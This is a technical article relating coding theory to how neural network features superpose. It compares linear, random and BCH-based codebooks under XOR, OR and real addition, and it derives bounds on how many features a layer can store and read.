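# Linear and random codebooks for neural features, and what happens when codewords are added

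## Features as codewords and the three ways codewords can be added

The numbers that a neural network layer outputs for a given input, called its activations, form a vector. Interpretability researchers often treat this vector as a sum of vectors, one for each property of the input that the network represents. These properties are called features, such as "the text is in French" or "there is a curve at this spot". When two features are active together, their vectors add, and later layers have to work from the sum.

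Coding theory, the mathematics of reliable communication, studies sets of codewords and what happens when codewords from one set are combined. In a linear code, a certain kind of sum of two codewords is always another codeword. If a network's features had that structure, two active features might be mistaken for a third that is absent. In a set of codewords drawn at random, two rarely sum to a third. Whether this difference matters in a neural network depends on how the network adds codewords and how it reads the result. No published experiment appears to compare linear and random codes on this point inside a network, so most of the answer has to come from algebra and from experiments on related questions.

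### Features, directions and codebooks

Most of this work assumes the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which each feature has its own direction in activation space. If two features with vectors W₁ and W₂ are active at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. The paper calls this superposition.

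A readout is a computation that scores how strongly a given feature is present. The simplest kind takes the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's own vector, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. When feature directions overlap, the readout for one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "code" for the assignment of features to directions. Similarly, this report calls the vector of one feature a codeword, the set of all such vectors a codebook, and the vector that results when two or more features are active a mixture.

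The comparison of features to codewords predates the interest in superposition. The supplement to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) treats a classifier's average activation for each class as a codeword sent over a noisy channel. Only one class is correct at a time, so codewords never add in that setting. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes each feature as a code over neurons, and two codes that share few neurons give nearly perpendicular activation vectors. Training can produce such codes. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to handle 100 features and found that each feature had its own group of five to seven neurons, which can be written as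 a string of 50 bits.

In superposition, much of the disturbance comes from other codewords in the same codebook, whereas on a telephone line it is random noise. It therefore matters what sums of codewords look like.

### Linear codes, random codes and a small example

*Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Raviv, 2024) collects the relevant definitions. Hyperdimensional computing represents each item by a long vector, typically with 1,000 to 10,000 random entries. A binary code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, of fixed length n. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. Their modulo-2 sum, or XOR, has a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. A code is linear if the XOR of any two of its codewords is also a codeword, a property called closure under XOR.

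The two standard ways to specify a linear code are a generator matrix and a parity-check matrix. The rows of a generator matrix are k basis words, and the codewords are the 2ᵏ XORs of subsets of these rows. A linear code with 2ᵏ codewords of length n is called an [n, k] code. Each row of a parity-check matrix selects some positions, and a string belongs to the code if it has an even number of 1s in every selection.

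The generator matrix of the [7,3] simplex code has the rows 0001111, 0110011 and 1010101. Its columns are the seven nonzero three-bit strings, in order from 001 to 111. The matrix in the Error Correction Zoo's *[7,3,4] simplex code* (2026) has the same columns in a different order, which only changes the order of the bits in each codeword. Besides 0000000, the code has seven codewords, and each can represent one feature.

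| Feature | Rows in the XOR | Codeword in bits | Codeword in ±1 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0001111 | + + + − − − − |
| B | 2 | 0110011 | + − − + + − − |
| C | 1 and 2 | 0111100 | + − − − − + + |
| D | 3 | 1010101 | − + − + − + − |
| E | 1 and 3 | 1011010 | − + − − + − + |
| F | 2 and 3 | 1100110 | − − + + − − + |
| G | 1, 2 and 3 | 1101001 | − − + − + + − |

One possible parity-check matrix has the rows 1110000, 1001100, 1000011 and 0101010. The codeword of A has 1s at positions 4 to 7. It passes all four checks because the rows have 1s at zero, two, two and two of those positions, all even numbers.

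In the last column of the table, bit 0 becomes the activation +1 and bit 1 becomes −1. The XOR of two bits then becomes the product of their signs, since equal signs give +1 and unequal signs give −1. Hamming distance and inner product can also be computed from each other. For two codewords x and y of length n with ±1 entries, Raviv gives the Hamming distance as (n − x·y)/2.

Every nonzero codeword in the table has four 1s. The XOR of two different nonzero codewords marks the places where they differ, and it is itself a nonzero codeword because the code is closed under XOR. Any two of them therefore differ in four places and agree in three, so the inner product of their ±1 vectors is 3 − 4 = −1. Each vector has length √7, so their overlap is −1/7, which is close to perpendicular for so short a code. The example has seven features in seven dimensions, so it has no superposition and only illustrates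 the algebra. The all-zero word gets no feature because adding it by XOR changes nothing.

A random code has no such structure, because an independent coin toss sets each bit of each codeword. A random linear code uses coin tosses only for the k rows of its generator matrix, and the remaining codewords are XORs of those rows. Ten random rows of length 1,000 therefore yield 1,024 codewords. Taken singly or in pairs, the nonzero codewords are as random as those of a random code. The two kinds of code differ only when three or more codewords are considered together, because in a linear code the XOR of any two codewords is also a codeword.

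### XOR, real addition and OR

There are three operations that people might have in mind when they talk of adding codewords, and they give different results. For features A and B:

| Operation | Result | Codeword? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modulo-2 sum (XOR of the bits) | 0111100 | Yes, that of C |
| Real sum (ordinary addition of the ±1 entries) | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2 | No |
| OR (1 where at least one bit is 1) | 0111111 | No |

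Linearity guarantees closure only under XOR. The real sum is not a codeword, because its entries are no longer +1 or −1. The OR in the table is still a string of bits, but it fails the last parity check because positions 2, 4 and 6 hold three 1s.

The real sum also preserves more information than the XOR or the OR, since both can be computed from it but neither alone is enough to recover it. Adding the bits of A and B as ordinary integers gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Replacing each 2 with 0 gives the XOR, and replacing each 2 with 1 gives the OR. Different pairs of words can still have the same real sum. For example, 00 + 11 and 01 + 10 both give 1, 1. Coding theorists study this problem as the binary adder channel, where two senders each choose a word and the receiver sees only the integer sum in each position. *A Continuous Projection Converse and a Weighted Construction* (2026) studies pairs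 of codebooks, one per sender, for which each sum comes from only one pair of words.

In the architecture that Raviv studies, real addition collects several items into a set, because the sum stays similar to every member. XOR ties two items together, such as a name and a telephone number, because the result resembles neither. Neural networks mix features by real addition, at least up to the next nonlinear step, so closure under XOR does not by itself make A and B together look like C. For this step, many networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. Under some conditions, these neurons bring back part of the XOR structure and with it spurious features, which a readout reports although they are not active.

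### Detecting, listing and counting features

How much harm a mixture does also depends on what a later layer must compute. The layer may have to detect whether a particular feature is present, list all the active features, or determine whether exactly one feature is active. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

In the simplex code with real addition and all features at strength 1, the inner-product readout for A gives 7 if A is active alone and 6 if B is also active. If B and D are active without A, it gives −2. With j active features, the score is 8 − j if A is among them and −j if it is not. A rule that reports A whenever the score is above zero is therefore right for all 128 combinations of the seven features. Seven such readouts, one per feature, give the full list of active features. But the rule doesn't distinguish A alone from the other 63 combinations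 that contain A. If strengths can vary, the raw score doesn't always distinguish them either, because A alone at six sevenths of its full strength scores 6, the same as A and B together at full strength.

With OR, counting the 1s separates pairs from single features without error, because every OR of two different codewords has six 1s and every single codeword has four. Listing the active features fails, since A with B, A with C and B with C all give 0111111. Detection can also fail, because all four 1s of C lie inside the OR of A and B, so a readout that checks only for those 1s reports C when C is absent. Such a readout lacks mixture rejection, the ability to respond to a single feature but less, or not at all, to a mixture of other features. Kautz and Singleton's superimposed codes, which *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) defines through OR, prevent this by requiring that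 no OR of up to a fixed number of codewords contains all the 1s of another codeword.

The same distinctions appear in the literature under other names. Raviv separates recall, which checks whether a given item is in a stored set, from recovery, which finds all the items. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the listing problem as "support recovery". Its introductory example represents red, green and blue as vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red, with red at one third and nothing else, then has exactly the same vector as salmon, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds, so no readout can tell the single feature from the mixture. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours may be active.

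A codebook's performance also depends on how often features are active together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where A is present without B and the model must not detect B, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the model must not mistake them for something else, such as A at double strength. If features are independent and each is active with probability p, the chance of alternating interference grows with p and that of simultaneous interference with p². When features are rare, a network can therefore do well on average with a codebook that handles mixtures badly. Shi and colleagues work through an extreme case in which two features share one dimension, with codewords +1 and −1. A ReLU readout recovers either feature perfectly when it is alone, but when both are active the codewords sum to zero, the same as when neither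 is active.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports measurements showing that language models react differently to single directions than to mixtures of two, but this difference does not yet establish how many features a model has.

### Composition against superposition

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, described the problem without using the terminology of linear codes. Olah (2023) discusses it in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using examples that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. The task is to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen kinds of object.

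A local code for objects in four colours and four shapes has sixteen neurons, one for each combination. It uses the most neurons of the three codes, but it can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle together with a blue square. A compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, and each object switches on one of each. This takes only eight neurons, but when two objects are in view, the code doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four bits have sixteen patterns, one for each kind of object.

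Olah argues that compositional and dense codes use the available activation patterns in different ways, rather than being more or less "distributed" versions of the same thing. With m on-off neurons, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can combine freely, their combinations take up 2ⁿ patterns, so at most m such features fit. If features never combine, 2ᵐ of them fit, but a network then needs a nonlinear step to read them. Elhage and colleagues had similarly remarked a year earlier that maximally dense codes make most sense for items that never occur together.

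In coding terms, the dense code is the linear code that contains every string. Any bitwise combination of two codewords therefore gives a string that already represents a single object, which leaves no pattern to represent two objects together. For example, 0011 and 0101 have the XOR 0110 and the OR 0111, which are both codewords for other objects.

Real features usually fall between the extremes. An object has one colour and one shape, so the compositional code uses only 16 of the 256 patterns on its eight neurons. Olah calls the unused or improbable regions "holes" and notes that a network can store more features there. One of Thorpe's codes does something like this. It represents green with one pair of neurons and square with another, and each neuron is used for several features.

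Mixtures can have their own patterns only if the codebook has holes, or strings that no feature uses, but holes alone don't guarantee this. In the simplex code, seven features occupy 7 of the 128 strings of seven bits, leaving 121 free. All 21 pairs of features produce free strings when combined with OR, but none do when combined with XOR.

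## Sums modulo 2, where a linear code cannot tell a mixture from a feature

In the simplex code, the XOR of any two features' codewords is the codeword of a third feature. The same is true of every linear code in which each nonzero codeword represents a feature. Suppose such a code has 2ᵏ codewords, and let a and c be two different nonzero ones. Their XOR, b = a ⊕ c, is also a codeword because the code is closed under XOR. It is nonzero because a and c differ, and it differs from both of them because neither is zero. Since a ⊕ b = c, the features represented by a and b together produce the codeword of c. For a given c, there are 2ᵏ − 2 choices of a, and this counts each pair twice, once for each member. For every feature, there are therefore 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 pairs of other features whose codewords XOR to its own.

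In the simplex code, k is 3 and each feature shares its codeword with three pairs. The codeword of C, for example, can come from A and B, D and G, or E and F. With ten basis words, there are 1,023 features, and each shares its codeword with 511 pairs.

Parity checks can't distinguish a mixture from a single feature. Each check counts the 1s in some positions of a string and passes if the count is even. If two strings both pass, so does their XOR, because each position where both have a 1 becomes 0, which lowers the combined count by two. A more complicated readout fails too, because the mixture and the single feature are the same string. With larger mixtures included, the seven features of the simplex code form 128 sets, but XOR reduces these to eight strings, each shared by 16 sets. For example, A, B and C together give 0000000, the same as no feature at all.

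The argument works only if the codebook contains every nonzero codeword. If only the k basis words represented features, each set of features would have its own XOR, but the code could represent only k features. A useful codebook has to contain more than k codewords but not all the nonzero ones.

### Coincidences among random codewords

Three codewords cause confusion when their XOR is zero, because each of them is then the XOR of the other two. If M codewords of length n are chosen at random, the third word of any triple matches the XOR of the first two in all n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are C(M,3) = M(M−1)(M−2)/6 triples, so the expected number that XOR to zero is C(M,3)/2ⁿ.

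Among seven random words of seven bits, the expected number of triples that XOR to zero is 35/128, or about 0.27, whereas the simplex code has seven. The gap grows quickly with length. A linear code with ten basis words has 1,023 nonzero codewords, and 174,251 triples of them XOR to zero. For 1,023 random words of 1,000 bits, the expected number of such triples is below 2⁻⁹⁷².

Activations are noisy, so the XOR of two codewords should not come close to a third codeword either. For a fraction δ below one half, at most 2^(n·h(δ)) binary strings of length n have δn or fewer 1s, where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1−δ) log₂(1−δ) is the binary entropy function. The expected number of triples in which the XOR of two codewords lies within δn bits of the third is therefore at most C(M,3) · 2^(−n(1−h(δ))). If the codebook has rate R, defined by M = 2^(Rn), this expected number goes to zero as n grows when R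 is below (1−h(δ))/3.

For δ = 0.1 the limit is a rate of about 0.177. A codebook of 2¹⁷⁰ random words of 1,000 bits is below it, and the chance that the sum of any two codewords comes within 100 bits of a third is less than one in ten million. A linear code with at least two basis words fails at every rate. This weakness is easy to miss when codewords are compared only two at a time, because Raviv's bound on the probability that all codewords are dissimilar is slightly better for random linear codes than for ordinary random ones.

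### Adding a fixed word to every codeword

A linear code can be changed slightly so that the sum of two codewords is never the codeword of a single feature. We XOR every codeword with a string z that is not in the code, so a becomes a ⊕ z. When the features that originally had codewords a and b are both active, the two copies of z cancel and the sum is a ⊕ b. This sum is in the original code, which shares no strings with the new codebook. If they shared one, z would be the XOR of two original codewords and so would be in the code.

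With three active features, one copy of z remains, so the sum a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ z is in the new codebook and represents a fourth feature. In general, the sum is in the codebook exactly when the number of active features is odd.

Taking 1111111 as the offset z inverts every bit of the simplex code. A becomes 1110000 and B becomes 1001100, and their XOR is 0111100. The inverted codewords of A to G each have three 1s, while the XOR of any two has four. The inverted zero word, 1111111, can represent an eighth feature. The XOR of each of the 28 pairs in this codebook differs from every single feature's codeword in at least three positions. But the pairs produce only seven distinct strings, four pairs to each, so a readout can detect that a pair is active but not which one. Each of the 56 triples still produces the codeword of an inactive feature. If features are independent and rare enough that triples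 are much less common than pairs, the offset prevents most of the errors.

A set of strings is sum-free if no XOR of two members is a member. In *Sidon sets, sum-free sets and linear codes*, Czerwinski and Pott (2023) show that XORing every member of a set with an offset z makes the set sum-free if and only if z is not the XOR of three of the original members, where a member may occur more than once. For a linear code, these triple XORs are the codewords, so any z outside the code works. They also note that a sum-free set contains at most half of all strings of a given length. Each set that reaches this limit consists of all strings that fail one particular parity check, such as the strings with an odd number of 1s.

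The smallest offset adds one bit to each codeword, set to 1 for every feature. In a pair, the two 1s cancel to 0. The extra bit therefore always distinguishes a pair from a single feature, but it may be the only bit that differs. The pair A and B gives 01111000, while C alone has 01111001, so an error in the last bit turns one into the other. Using ten copies of the extra bit would raise the difference to ten bits.

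A random z spreads the difference over the whole codeword. The number of bits by which a pair a ⊕ b differs from a feature c ⊕ z equals the distance between z and the codeword a ⊕ b ⊕ c, so every pair is far from every feature if z is far from every codeword. A random z falls within δn bits of a given codeword with probability at most 2^(−n(1−h(δ))). The probability that it falls this close to at least one of the 2ᵏ codewords is at most the sum of these probabilities, 2^(k−n(1−h(δ))). With k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.4, the sum is less than one in 500,000, so almost every z leaves every pair more than 400 bits away from every single feature.

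When codewords are written with ±1 entries, adding the offset z flips the signs at the same positions in every codeword. This doesn't change the inner product of any two codewords, so it doesn't affect an inner-product readout of a real sum. The offset matters only where a network computes something like an XOR.

### Using the columns of a parity-check matrix

A codebook can identify which pair is active only if each pair has a different string. One way to get this is to use the columns of a linear code's parity-check matrix as the codewords for the features. The linear code's own codewords then no longer represent features.

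The parity-check matrix given earlier for the simplex code has the columns 1110, 1001, 1000, 0101, 0100, 0011 and 0010. Used as codewords, they represent seven features in four bits, and none of the 21 pairs sums to the codeword of another feature. The simplex code's own codewords are almost twice as long, yet every pair of them sums to the codeword of a third feature. Different pairs of the four-bit codewords can still have the same sum, since 1001 ⊕ 1000 and 0101 ⊕ 0100 are both 0001.

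The minimum distance of the linear code determines how many active features such a codebook can handle. This distance is the smallest number of positions in which two of the code's codewords differ. Because the code is closed under XOR, it equals the smallest number of 1s in a nonzero codeword. All XORs of up to t columns are different exactly when the minimum distance is at least 2t + 1.

To see why, suppose that two different sets of at most t features have the same XOR. The columns of features in both sets cancel, so the remaining columns XOR to zero. The string with ones in the positions of the remaining columns and zeros elsewhere therefore passes every parity check. This makes it a nonzero codeword with at most 2t ones, which contradicts the minimum distance. Conversely, if a nonzero codeword has at most 2t ones, their positions can be split into two groups of at most t, and the columns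 in one group have the same XOR as the columns in the other.

Finding the active features is thus the same task as correcting errors. When a receiver applies the parity checks to a corrupted codeword, the result is the XOR of the parity-check matrix's columns at the error positions. An algorithm that locates up to t errors can also identify up to t active features.

Mathematicians call a codebook a *Sidon set* if different pairs of codewords have different XORs, or equivalently if no four different codewords XOR to zero. Füredi, in *Superimposed codes*, groups Sidon sets with sum-free sets and with the corresponding codes for OR. Czerwinski and Pott (2023) state that the columns form a sum-free set if the minimum distance is at least 4, and a set that is both sum-free and Sidon if the minimum distance is at least 5. According to *Thin Sidon sets and the nonlinearity of vectorial Boolean functions*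 (2022), the connection between Sidon sets and codes of distance 5 seems to have been folklore.

### Fifteen features in eight bits

BCH codes, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, supply suitable columns for any t. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, in *Low Complexity Schemes for the Random Access Gaussian Channel*, use them for radio devices that transmit at the same time, and credit the idea to Lindström. Each codeword consists of t blocks of k bits. The first block is a nonzero string α, and the others are its odd powers α³, α⁵ and so on up to α²ᵗ⁻¹. The powers are computed in a finite field, a number system with 2ᵏ elements in which addition is XOR and division by any nonzero element is possible.

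With k = 4 and t = 2, the codebook has 15 features in eight bits, each with a codeword (α, α³). The bits of α are the coefficients of a polynomial in x, so 0010 stands for x and 0011 for x + 1, and multiplication uses the rule x⁴ = x + 1. The feature with α = 0001 has the codeword 0001 0001, and the one with α = 0010 has 0010 1000. Their XOR is 0011 1001. Only the feature with α = 0011 has the same first half, but its codeword is 0011 1111, so the second half shows that the XOR is a mixture.

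The same comparison works for every pair. Let u and v be the two halves of the string that a readout receives. A single feature satisfies v = u³. For two active features α and β, u = α + β and v = α³ + β³, and factoring v gives αβ = v/u + u². Neither α nor β is zero, so αβ is not zero and v differs from u³. The readout can then recover α and β from their sum and product, as the two solutions of y² + uy + αβ = 0. The empty set, the 15 single features and the 105 pairs therefore give 121 different strings.

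Three active features never produce the codeword of a single feature, because that would require four columns that XOR to zero, and this code has none. They can produce the same string as a pair, however, because some sets of five columns do XOR to zero.

Randomly chosen codewords do much worse at this size. Fifteen random eight-bit words contain 1,365 sets of four, and each set XORs to zero with probability 1/256, so we expect about 5.3 ambiguous sets. Each ambiguous set can be split into two pairs in three ways, and in every split the two pairs have the same XOR, which makes them indistinguishable. We also expect about 1.8 triples in which the XOR of two features' codewords equals the codeword of the third.

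The BCH codebook is close to the largest possible. Czerwinski and Pott found by computer search that the largest Sidon set of eight-bit strings has 18 members, or 17 if it must also be sum-free.

### How the number of features grows with the number of bits

We can compare the methods for longer codewords with simple counts. Let r be the codeword length, and suppose the codebook must distinguish all single features and pairs.

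- **BCH columns:** they give 2^(r/2) − 1 features when r is even.
- **Random words:** the expected number of sets of four that XOR to zero is about M⁴/(24 · 2ʳ). It reaches one when M is about 2.2 · 2^(r/4).
- **Random words with deletions:** draw a larger codebook and delete one word from each set that causes confusion. Starting with about 1.8 · 2^(r/3) words, one has to delete a quarter of them and keeps about 1.36 · 2^(r/3).

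No method can do much better than BCH columns. Each pair must have a different nonzero string, so M(M−1)/2 can be at most 2ʳ − 1, which limits M to roughly 1.41 · 2^(r/2).

| Codebook | Features in 20 bits | Features in 40 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | about 70 | about 2,300 |
| Random words with deletions | about 140 | about 14,000 |
| BCH columns | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Upper limit from counting pairs | about 1,450 | about 1.48 million |

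A well-chosen algebraic codebook therefore holds far more features than a random one of the same length. This advantage matters most when bits are scarce, because with 1,000 bits even a random codebook can hold more than 2²⁵⁰ features before we expect an ambiguous set of four.

The maximum size of a Sidon set is hard to determine exactly, and Czerwinski and Pott (2024), in *On large Sidon sets*, describe it as unknown for strings of 11 or more bits. They constructed a Sidon set of 192 strings of 15 bits. The previous record was 152, and the upper bound is 254. Their method starts from functions F for which the strings (x, F(x)) form a Sidon set, such as the cube function in the BCH example. Cryptographers study these functions because they make ciphers resistant to certain attacks.

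*The Walsh spectrum of the Dobbertin APN function* (Kölsch, 2026) settled a question about one such function that had been open for more than 20 years. The result gives the largest known infinite family of Sidon sets for strings of 10m − 1 bits, for any positive whole number m. For m = 3, the set contains 16,672 strings of 29 bits. These improvements are small compared with the total, because the growth rate was already known. Kölsch cites bounds showing that 1,000 features need at least 19 bits to keep pairs distinct, and BCH columns do this with 20.

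### Noise, strengths and too many active features

Different strings can still be close together. In the eight-bit BCH codebook, 121 of the 256 strings are possible results, so a single wrong bit can turn one result into another. Ericson and Levenshtein (1994), in *Superimposed codes in the Hamming space*, studied this problem for a channel that outputs the XOR of the codewords sent, possibly with errors. At most m of T users are active, each with a set of codewords to choose from, and the receiver has to identify both the active users and their messages. For features, this would correspond to a codebook in which each feature can take several values. The paper gives explicit constructions that tolerate a certain number of errors and proves that some of them are the best possible.

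Ordentlich and Polyanskiy handle noise with a second linear code, whose closure under XOR is an advantage here. Each device chooses a BCH column as its message, encodes it with the second code, and sends the result in ±1 form. The receiver gets the real sum of these signals plus noise, corrects for the number of active devices, and reduces modulo 2, which leaves a noisy XOR of several codewords. Since the second code is linear, that XOR is itself a codeword without the noise, and an ordinary decoder can recover it as if there were only one sender. The BCH structure then separates the messages.

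The same combination would protect the 15 features in the example. The Golay code is a linear code with 12 basis words of 24 bits and a minimum distance of 8. Encoding the eight-bit strings with eight of its basis words would keep any two of the 121 results at least eight bits apart. Each codeword would be three times as long, but a readout could correct up to three wrong bits.

Distinct results also don't guarantee that a simple readout can find a feature. *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* considers a receiver that looks for one user and treats all others as noise. If the codewords come from fair coin tosses, the others flip each bit of the user's codeword with probability one half, and no information gets through. The receiver does better if one of the two bit values is rare. When the number of active users, T, is large and the rare value has probability about 0.2/T, the users can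 together transmit about 0.31 bits of information per bit sent. BCH columns avoid the problem because the decoder works on all active features together. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's decoder doesn't have to test each of the 2ᵏ − 1 codewords in turn, and the number of field operations it needs is proportional to kt².

The book also gives a version in which active users have different strengths. Each user's codeword is a column of the parity-check matrix of a Reed–Solomon code, whose symbols are blocks of bits, and each active user multiplies its codeword by a nonzero field element. With codewords of 2t symbols, the receiver can recover up to t active users and their multipliers. The multipliers are elements of a finite field, so they do not behave like the real-valued strengths of neural features. Codebooks of parity-check columns are still in use, and *Unsourced Random Access* (Andreev, Rybin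 and Frolov, 2025) includes one among its standard designs for wireless networks.

All these codebooks have a limit on the number of active features. In *Sign-Compute-Resolve for Tree Splitting Random Access* (2016), a receiver with too many active users can still compute the sum of their data but cannot identify who contributed to it. It can detect the overload because the codewords use arithmetic modulo a number larger than 2, and their first symbols add up to the number of active users. With arithmetic modulo 2, the extra bit described above shows only whether the number active is odd or even.

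## Sums of real numbers, where low overlap protects both kinds of codebook

Networks mix features by ordinary addition, and there the ambiguity that closure causes usually disappears. The real sum of two ±1 codewords a and b still contains their XOR, because it is zero exactly where a ⊕ b has a 1. An inner-product readout doesn't respond to it, however. In ±1 form, the codeword c = a ⊕ b has the entries aᵢbᵢ. Since aᵢ² and bᵢ² are both 1, its readout is

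(a + b)·c = Σ(aᵢ·aᵢbᵢ + bᵢ·aᵢbᵢ) = Σbᵢ + Σaᵢ,

which is just the sum of all the entries of a and b.

In the simplex code, the entries of every nonzero codeword add up to −1. So when A and B are active, they each score 6, while C scores −2, the same as every other absent feature.

The gap of 8 between A and C comes from the two positions where A and B both have a 1. At such a position, a + b is −2, a is −1 and c is +1, so the readout for a gains 2 and the readout for c loses 2. At all other positions the two readouts gain the same amount. The readout for a therefore exceeds the readout for c by four times the number of 1s that a and b share. If a and b share no 1s, all three codewords score the same, and closure is as harmful as it was with XOR. In a random linear code, two codewords share 1s in about a quarter of the n positions, so the gap is about n, the full score of a single feature.

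### How many active features a threshold can separate

The same reasoning extends to larger mixtures and to codebooks of any kind. From here on, k is the number of active features, M the number of features in the codebook and n the number of dimensions. Suppose that every codeword has length 1 and that the overlap of any two is between −μ and μ. Coding theorists call such a codebook μ-incoherent. With k features active at strength 1, an active feature's readout is 1 plus k − 1 overlaps, so it is at least 1 − (k−1)μ. An absent feature's readout is a sum of k overlaps, so it is at most kμ. A threshold separates the two groups if

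kμ < 1 − (k−1)μ, or equivalently μ < 1/(2k−1).

The midpoint between the two limits, (1 + μ)/2, doesn't depend on k, so one threshold works for every mixture of up to k features. Raviv proves the same condition, written as ε < 1/(4k−2) with μ = 2ε, for hyperdimensional tables of keys and values. If strengths vary between some minimum α and 1, the active readouts can fall to α − (k−1)μ, and the condition becomes μ < α/(2k−1).

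We can also ask how closely a mixture resembles an absent feature once both have the same length. The squared length of the mixture is k plus k(k−1) overlaps, so it is at least k(1 − (k−1)μ). The overlap between the mixture and any absent feature is therefore at most

μ√k / √(1 − (k−1)μ).

For two active features and μ = 0.1, the mixture's overlap with an absent feature is at most about 0.15, while its overlap with each active feature is at least 0.67. The derivation holds whether or not the absent feature is the XOR of the active ones.

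The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the simplex code, μ is 1/7, which guarantees correct readouts for up to three active features, but a threshold at zero reads all 128 combinations correctly. The guarantee covers the worst case, where every overlap pushes a readout in the wrong direction. In the simplex code, every overlap is negative, which lowers both active and absent readouts.

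### Overlaps in random and random linear codebooks

A random codebook is unlikely to contain two codewords with a large overlap. The overlap of two random ±1 codewords is the average of n fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average lies outside the range from −μ to μ is at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). There are M(M−1)/2 pairs of codewords, so the probability that at least one pair has an overlap outside this range is at most M²e^(−nμ²/2).

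A random linear codebook needs fewer checks, because the inner product of two codewords is the sum of the entries of their XOR, which is another nonzero codeword. It is enough for each of the M − 1 nonzero codewords to have about as many 1s as 0s. Raviv gives the resulting bound as Me^(−nμ²/2), which grows with M instead of M². The derivation omits the factor of 2 for deviations in both directions, and including it gives 2Me^(−nμ²/2). The bound for ordinary random codes already includes this factor, which cancels the division by 2 in the number of pairs.

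For M = 2²⁰ (about a million) features, 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, these bounds give μ ≈ 0.254 for a random codebook and μ ≈ 0.196 for a random linear one. The threshold condition then guarantees two active features for the random codebook and three for the linear one. The linear codebook's advantage doesn't just come from a tighter proof, because a normal approximation also puts its largest overlap lower, at around 0.155 in a typical linear codebook compared with 0.22 in a typical random one.

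Closure causes this difference by making large overlaps occur in batches. If one codeword w has unusually few 1s, every codeword a has the same large overlap with a ⊕ w, so about half a million pairs have that overlap. The expected number of pairs above any given overlap is the same for both kinds of codebook, but a linear codebook has either very many such pairs or none. Raviv concludes that hyperdimensional computing loses nothing by using random linear codes. They also take less space, since 20 basis words of 1,000 bits each replace a list of a million codewords. Raviv's recovery algorithms use closure to shorten the search for the members of a sum.

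Careful design can reduce overlaps much further. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among M codewords in n dimensions is at least √((M−n)/(n(M−1))), or about 0.032 for a million features in 1,000 dimensions. *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour, 2009) describes codebooks that come close to this bound. One of them, based on Kerdock codes, has entries 1, i, −1 and −i and is closed under entrywise multiplication. With 512 complex entries per codeword, or 1,024 real ones, it has 262,144 codewords and a largest overlap of about 0.044. A threshold can then read any set of 11 active features, compared with two or three for random and random linear codebooks of the same size.

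### How many features a layer can store and read

These guarantees require low overlap, but a readout could use a vector other than the feature's own codeword. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) bounded the number of dimensions needed when both the codewords and the readout vectors can be chosen freely. They required each readout to be within a fixed error ε of the true strength for every mixture of up to k features with strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that, for M features, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log M is enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(M/k) are necessary. So the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of active features can grow only roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions.

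The proof that k² log M dimensions suffice uses random ±1 vectors. If all overlaps are below ε/k, then any k of them add up to less than ε, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that random codewords can have overlaps this low. Random linear codewords can too, and by the bounds above they need only about half as many dimensions for large M, because ln M replaces 2 ln M.

No other codebook can do much better. A table of how much each feature contributes to every readout has rank at most n, but a theorem by Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If n is too small, any group of about M/4k features therefore contains a pair in which one disturbs the other's readout by more than ε/k. From this, Garg and colleagues use Turán's theorem on graphs to show that some readout receives such disturbances from at least 2k features. At least k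 of these disturbances have the same sign, and if the features causing them are active together, the readout is off by more than ε. The result is almost the same when features are either on or off and the readout only has to compare a score with a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't help.

Garg and colleagues also show that low overlap between codewords isn't necessary. Adding the same long vector to every codeword makes them nearly parallel, but readout vectors that are nearly perpendicular to the added vector still work. But if codewords and readout vectors all have lengths close to 1, different codewords must be nearly perpendicular.

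The factor k² comes from requiring every mixture to be readable. In most mixtures, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the total interference on a readout is typically about √(k/n) and rarely close to kμ. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixes one set of active features and draws the codebook at random. All interference then stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ), which grows with k instead of k². Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of k, M and n, and found that a normal approximation predicts the failure rate well when failures are rare.

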